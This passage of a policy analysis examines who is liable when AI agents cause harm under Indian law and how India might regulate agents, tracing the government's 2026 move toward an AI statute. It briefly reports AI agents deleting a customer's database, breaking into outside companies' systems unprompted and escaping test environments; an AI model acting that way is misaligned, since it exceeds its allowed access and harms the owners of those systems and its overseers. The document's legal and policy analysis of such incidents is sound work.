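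Anthropic would be the hardest to sue. PocketOS would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently in training, and Anthropic holds the records that could prove it. The agent's behaviour may also have come from a combination of training, Cursor's software and the user's instructions, a difficulty Rajah & Tann Asia notes in Singapore law. Finally, common-law courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial loss, so PocketOS would have to persuade the court that deleting a database damages property. The law on this is unsettled, especially when the owner gets the data back.

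Section 43 of the Information Technology Act does not require a claimant to prove carelessness, but PocketOS could still struggle to win compensation under it. The section applies to anyone who deletes information from a computer without permission from its owner or whoever is in charge of it, and an adjudicating officer can hear claims of up to ₹5 crore. PocketOS had put the agent to work itself, and the agent used PocketOS's own token. Cursor and Anthropic could answer that they had supplied a tool and deleted nothing, and Railway could answer that it had carried out an authenticated request from its customer. The related criminal offence requires dishonesty or fraud, so it would be very hard to punish anyone for an accident like this.

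The contract claim against Railway is therefore the most realistic, subject to whatever cap applies. By contrast, section 43 suits the logistics company in the earlier example, whose contracts a foreign developer's agent copied, because the company never gave the agent permission and the Act covers conduct abroad that involves a computer in India. The developer could still argue that the agent's unplanned intrusion was not the developer's own act, and no Indian court appears to have decided the point.

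### Strict liability or fault

Under a fault-based rule, victims recover damages only if they can show that someone was careless. Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for the product or activity pays for the harm, however careful they were. India already has an unusually severe version for dangerous industries. After a gas leak in Delhi, the Supreme Court held in *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* (1987) that a company engaged in a hazardous activity must compensate the victims of an accident, without the exceptions that English law allowed. A coding tool is very different from a chemical plant, so Parliament would probably have to create any strict liability rule for agents.

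The advantage of strict liability is greatest when outsiders can't see which precautions a developer has skipped. Suppose 10,000 companies use a coding agent, and each year ten of them lose a database, at a cost of ₹50 lakh per company. The developer could prevent eight of those losses by spending ₹1 crore a year on retraining the model.

| Rule | Developer's cost without retraining | Developer's cost with retraining |
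|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ₹5 crore | ₹2 crore |
| Fault, if victims can always prove carelessness | ₹5 crore | ₹1 crore |
| Fault, if they can prove it in one case in ten | ₹50 lakh | ₹1 crore |

Retraining would cost ₹1 crore and save customers ₹4 crore, so it is worth doing. In the last row, however, the developer saves money by not retraining. The difficulty of suing Anthropic in the PocketOS case suggests that this row is the realistic one. Strict liability also compensates the two companies still harmed after retraining. Spread over all the customers, that compensation would add ₹1,000 a year to each one's price.

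The case for fault-based liability is that customers can prevent losses too. PocketOS could have kept a separate backup or denied the agent access to live data. If customers expect the developer to pay for every loss, they have less reason to take such precautions. A law could reduce compensation for careless customers, but courts would then have to investigate fault after all. Developers also don't know what a customer has connected to the agent, so they can't easily set a price that covers the risk. A start-up with few assets might go bankrupt after one large claim and leave the victim unpaid, unless the law also required it to buy insurance.

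Supporters of fault-based liability can add that judges know how to adapt it. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* reports that a British legal taskforce and a Singapore working group both found that contract and negligence law may handle many cases with some adaptation. Their view is relevant to India because its negligence law comes largely from English law. The Singapore group, more than 20 lawyers and other specialists convened by IMDA, the country's infocomm regulator, also examined how strict liability might work. It warned that if the matter is left to contracts, every company in the chain will rely on disclaimers and leave end users with the loss, according to Hogan Lovells' *IMDA discussion paper explores legal responsibility for AI agents*.

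A rule can also keep fault or defect as the test but make it easier to prove. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, 2026) discusses European presumptions of causation, under which a court may assume the causal link unless the defendant disproves it. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and allows such presumptions in technically complex cases. The directive would not help PocketOS, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The paper proposes basing liability in India on control, which would make Railway responsible for the deletion delay and PocketOS responsible for the stray token.

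For businesses that choose to use an agent, a control-based rule with easier proof seems fairer than strict liability, since they decide what the agent can reach. The argument for strict liability is much stronger when the victim is a bystander. Hugging Face and the Indian organisations in CERT-In's October advisory had not agreed to any terms, although some had left credentials exposed. During a developer's own tests, the developer also trains the model, runs the agent and keeps the logs, so responsibility does not have to be traced through a chain of suppliers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also places the most important gaps in liability for agents with developers. If India adopted strict liability for these cases, a victim who won in an Indian court could still need an American court to make a developer in California pay.

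## How the rules could be made binding, and how far the government has gone

Only Parliament could make developers strictly liable for their tests, but the government and its regulators could impose several of the other proposals under powers they already have. By October 2026 ministers had also promised a law on AI, but in early December MeitY still had not published the consultation paper the law was meant to start from.

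### Four legal routes

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Whom it reaches | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Act of Parliament | The cabinet approves a bill and both houses pass it | From three days to several years, and often longer for the detailed rules | Anyone the Act names, including companies abroad | Whatever Parliament sets |
| Rules under the Information Technology Act | MeitY | About four months for the 2026 rules on AI-generated content | Mainly online platforms | Mostly the loss of legal protection for what users post |
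| CERT-In directions | CERT-In | Two to five months from publication in 2022 | Almost any organisation, but only on cybersecurity | Up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore, or both |
| Orders by a sector regulator | The regulator, such as the RBI | Immediate for one bank, often a year or more for general rules | The companies it supervises | Fines and limits on the company's business |

Of these, only an Act could create a new regulator for frontier models. It can also carry much larger penalties than the others, such as the data protection act's fines of up to ₹250 crore. But it can be very slow. A government committee began work on data protection in 2017 and Parliament passed the act in 2023, yet in August 2026 its provisions on children's data had still not taken full effect, as Nadkarni mentions.

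Parliament can move much faster when the government wants it to. In August 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, introduced a bill banning online games played for money, and the president signed it two days later. That pace leaves almost no time for scrutiny, and definitions would be harder to settle for AI agents than for betting. When Parliament isn't sitting, the cabinet can ask the president to issue an ordinance, which lapses unless Parliament approves it within six weeks of meeting again.

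MeitY can make rules under the Information Technology Act without a vote in Parliament, which can later change or annul them. The ministry published draft rules on AI-generated content in October 2025 and had them in force by 20 February 2026. They give platforms three hours to remove material that a court or competent authority has flagged.

Such rules can't go further than the Act. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that let a government unit label online posts about the government as false, partly because the rule exceeded the Act. Parliament passed the Act in 2000 to deal mainly with electronic records, computer crime and companies that carry other people's material, so a developer would have a good chance of overturning a rule made under it about how to train a model.

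CERT-In can issue directions on its own authority. It published its six-hour reporting rule in April 2022, and most organisations had to comply from late June, while small firms had until September. A year later Parliament raised the maximum fine for ignoring a direction from ₹1 lakh to ₹1 crore, which is still a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

The same directions also required providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and traffic, to keep customers' names for five years. Several large providers escaped this rule by removing their servers from India and continuing to serve Indian customers from abroad. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, acknowledged that many VPN companies still did not register in India (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). A foreign AI developer could escape Indian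 rules in the same way, unless it had Indian customers or staff that it did not want to lose.

Sector regulators have the strongest powers, but over far fewer companies. The RBI can give a bank binding directions, restrict its business, and fine it up to ₹1 crore or twice the sum involved, whichever is larger. In December 2020, after repeated outages at HDFC Bank, the RBI ordered it to stop launching new digital services, and took 15 months to lift the order completely. The securities regulator already has a binding rule on AI, which since February 2025 has made the firms it supervises responsible for the AI tools they use, including those they buy from others.

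But India has no equivalent of the RBI for hiring, one of the four areas where Mangalwedhe wants binding rules. In public services, another of the four, the government itself deploys the agents, so it could write limits on them into its contracts. Vaishnaw said in October that the government would draw up a list of approved AI firms, which could then bid for departments' projects, according to The New Indian Express. The government could require independent testing and prompt incident reports for a place on that list.

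Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported on 9 November that the government may also ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, to reduce dependence on foreign models. Agents built on Indian models can also misuse passwords, so these sectors would need the same limits on their agents.

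### Which proposals need a new law

The table sorts the proposals from the press debate by the powers each would need. The sorting is based on an interpretation of the statutes, and a court might classify some proposals differently.

| Proposal | What existing powers allow | What appears to need an Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | The RBI can require it for a bank's agent, and make a bank use only models that have passed | A direct duty on developers, or a right to inspect their laboratories |
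| Tiered access to powerful models | The government can limit what its own departments use | A duty on developers to vet customers |
| Limits on what agents may do | CERT-In can require security measures, and the RBI can set limits for banks | Limits for other reasons in areas without a regulator, such as hiring |
| Incident reporting | CERT-In already requires reports of intrusions | A general duty to report harm such as unfair refusals |
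| Delaying a model's release | The government can block a service on security grounds, and the RBI can stop a bank from launching an agent | A general power to hold back an unsafe model |
| Strict liability for developers' tests | None | All of it |

CERT-In could probably require more incident reporting than it has. Its definition of an incident would usually cover an agent that breaks out of its test environment, so it could issue a direction requiring developers to report such escapes, although the direction would be hard to enforce abroad.

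The power to delay a release, which Padmanabhuni wants for his regulator, has a partial precedent. On 29 June 2026, WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, announced that it would offer optional usernames. MeitY feared that criminals would exploit the feature. According to Nadkarni, MeitY gave WhatsApp three days to explain why it should not face action under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, and asked it to delay the Indian launch until the ministry had finished consulting.

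Section 79 protects "intermediaries", companies that carry other people's material, from liability for it as long as they follow the rules. WhatsApp carries so many messages that it would be in serious trouble without this protection. It therefore had reason to take the ministry's request seriously, although no provision of the Act requires approval for a new feature. Nadkarni notes that the episode raised questions about whether the ministry was using the protection to make companies seek approval before launch.

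The same threat would work less well against an AI developer. An AI model generates its own answers, so its developer may not be an intermediary and may have no such protection to lose. The politician Manish Tewari asked the government in Parliament whether chatbots qualify, and the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service and what the AI system does. The threat would have almost no force for a model still in testing, because the developer isn't offering Indians a service.

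Section 69A of the Act lets the government block a service in India on grounds such as national security and public order. It used this power to ban TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020. The government could block a foreign chatbot if it could show such a danger. But it would have to act against a particular service, and a general doubt about whether the developer had tested the model properly might not be enough. Even after a block, companies abroad could still use the model.

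Sometimes the government can block an app just by asking the stores that distribute it. In July it asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps after people used them to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely. Removal can cut off a consumer app, but it wouldn't affect the many companies that connect their agents directly to a developer's servers.

### Calls for a statute in September

On 10 September, Pavan Duggal, a Supreme Court lawyer who specialises in cyber law, called for dedicated legislation on AI. He argued that people in India act when the law compels them, and that recommendations and voluntary guidelines often have no effect (Chundawat, 2026, *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty*). He said no country had yet passed a law specifically on agentic AI. He wants India to set a standard for the global south, and he wants people to have rights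 against AI.

Duggal's point about voluntary guidelines is too sweeping, because many companies already restrict their agents to protect their own data and money. His point is stronger for harm to outsiders, which a company has much less reason to spend money preventing. He also based his urgency on a forecast that AI with general human-level abilities could arrive by early 2027, but the argument for a statute doesn't depend on that forecast, because agents had already broken into outside companies' systems.

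Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (18 September 2026) was more hopeful, arguing that Indian legislation could start shaping AI safety immediately, benefit India and set an example of inclusive governance for other emerging economies. A law that India could enforce would be a more useful example than an ambitious one that foreign developers ignored.

At the end of the month Pattanaik argued that the content of the law matters more than whether it passes. He would borrow the risk-based design of the EU's AI Act, learn from Europe's mistakes and build on India's public digital infrastructure, its shared systems for identity and payments. That infrastructure could help with agents in particular. For example, if the national payment system could recognise payments made by agents, it could hold large ones until a person approved them, whichever company had built the agent.

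### The government's change of position

The government had considered regulating AI before, with little result. It told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not planning an AI law, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. Three years later, the Information Technology Act of 2000 was still in force.

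On 19 December 2025, six weeks after MeitY published its guidelines, the government told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

Within five months officials were instead describing a single legal framework. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported on 29 April 2026 that unnamed senior officials expected the newly formed AIGEG to push for it. The framework would cover every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models, so it would apply to foreign developers too. AIGEG can't make law itself, but its chairman is Vaishnaw, whose ministry would prepare the bill.

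Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India in June that the current law long predated the rapid rise of AI and that a new framework might be necessary. On 3 July Krishnan went further, saying that existing laws had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) adds that he would not give a date, because officials can prepare a draft but don't control when a law comes out. On 9 July he said the ministry would start consulting interested groups and begin drafting.

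Krishnan made his remarks on 3 July, a week before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and more than two months before the three September articles, so neither the attack nor the articles can have started the government's move towards a law. They may have strengthened the case for one, but officials had also been following the dangers of AI independently.

On 7 August the government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, cited agents from Anthropic and Meta that had hacked other institutions "without being prompted to do so". The Pioneer's *Build AI safeguards before adoption* (2026) reports that he urged financial companies to strengthen their security before adopting AI on a large scale. He did not ask for a statute.

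The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, spoke at a financial technology conference in Mumbai on 11 September. Syed (2026), in *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman Warns of AI Influencing Elections*, reports that agentic AI was one of her particular concerns. She wanted more scrutiny of high-risk uses before and after deployment, and said that "responsibility must remain human and institutional". She argued that the more serious a decision's consequences, the more people need a way to have it reviewed, explained and appealed.

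These are mostly duties for deployers, and the RBI could impose many of them on banks. But Sitharaman also mentioned an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over fears that self-improving AI would kill people, and asked whether the warning deserved close examination. According to The Hitavada's *Nirmala urges AI guardrails, industry platform as technology goes global* (2026), she said that society is left to deal with "AI going rogue" unless safeguards arrive quickly and keep up with the technology. Rules for Indian banks would do little to reduce that risk, which begins with the developer.

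### The consultation paper

On 8 October Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Such a framework combines law with technical measures. For example, a law might require deepfakes to be labelled, and software might attach the label automatically. For agents, a payment system might reject any transfer above the legal limit.

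Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, saying that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation. By then he was promising the consultation paper in the "coming weeks". He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no duties for them. He also urged the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. EconoTimes notes that he did not explain why the government had changed its mind since December.

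The topics he announced overlap only partly with what the September articles wanted for agents:

| Announced topic | What it could do about agents |
|---|---|
| Safety | Could include testing, limits on actions and a power to delay releases, depending on how MeitY defines it |
| Cybersecurity | Could include intrusions by agents and compulsory reports of them |
| Deepfakes | Very little, since they concern what AI produces |
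| Harm to users, including psychological disorders | Could protect a bank's customers, but not bystanders such as Hugging Face |
| Skills and inclusion | Could train testers and inspectors, if the government chose to |

Reports of the announcement don't mention tiered access or independent inspection of developers. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, lists much the same topics, including a "human-first approach". The consultation paper may still include both measures, since a minister's summary at a public event leaves a lot out.

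Vaishnaw called safety the most important subject, but described it as "safety-related to AI use". Taken literally, that would exclude a developer's internal tests, where the July break-in began. One spoken phrase is weak evidence of what he meant, but the paper will need to state whether "use" includes testing. He also said industry must take "the primary responsibility" for the risks, which is equally consistent with a law that puts heavy duties on companies and with voluntary commitments.

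He spent more time on deepfakes, which suit MeitY's existing methods. People can see a deepfake, complain about it and have a platform remove it within three hours. The victim of an agent's intrusion may never notice it, as in CERT-In's October cases, so under a law modelled on the deepfake rules there may be nobody to complain.

The month ended on 8 November without a consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The paper was already four weeks late by then,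 so MeitY may also have had other developments in mind.

A four-week delay is short by the standards of Indian AI policy. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. It had still not prepared the second by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

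MeitY's reason is plausible, because a paper written in October might have missed a risk that looked urgent in December. But companies will keep releasing new models, and a consultation paper is only meant to collect views, so it can include questions about encryption without answering them. The eventual law could also leave technical details, such as which models it covers, to rules that the ministry can update without going back to Parliament.

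If MeitY published the paper in January 2027 and allowed two months for comments, it could perhaps have a bill ready for the parliamentary session that usually starts in July. The detailed rules under the data protection act came more than two years after Parliament passed it. At that pace, developers would have no detailed duties under an AI law until late 2029. CERT-In and the RBI don't have to wait for the paper and could turn much of their existing advice on agents into binding directions in 2027.
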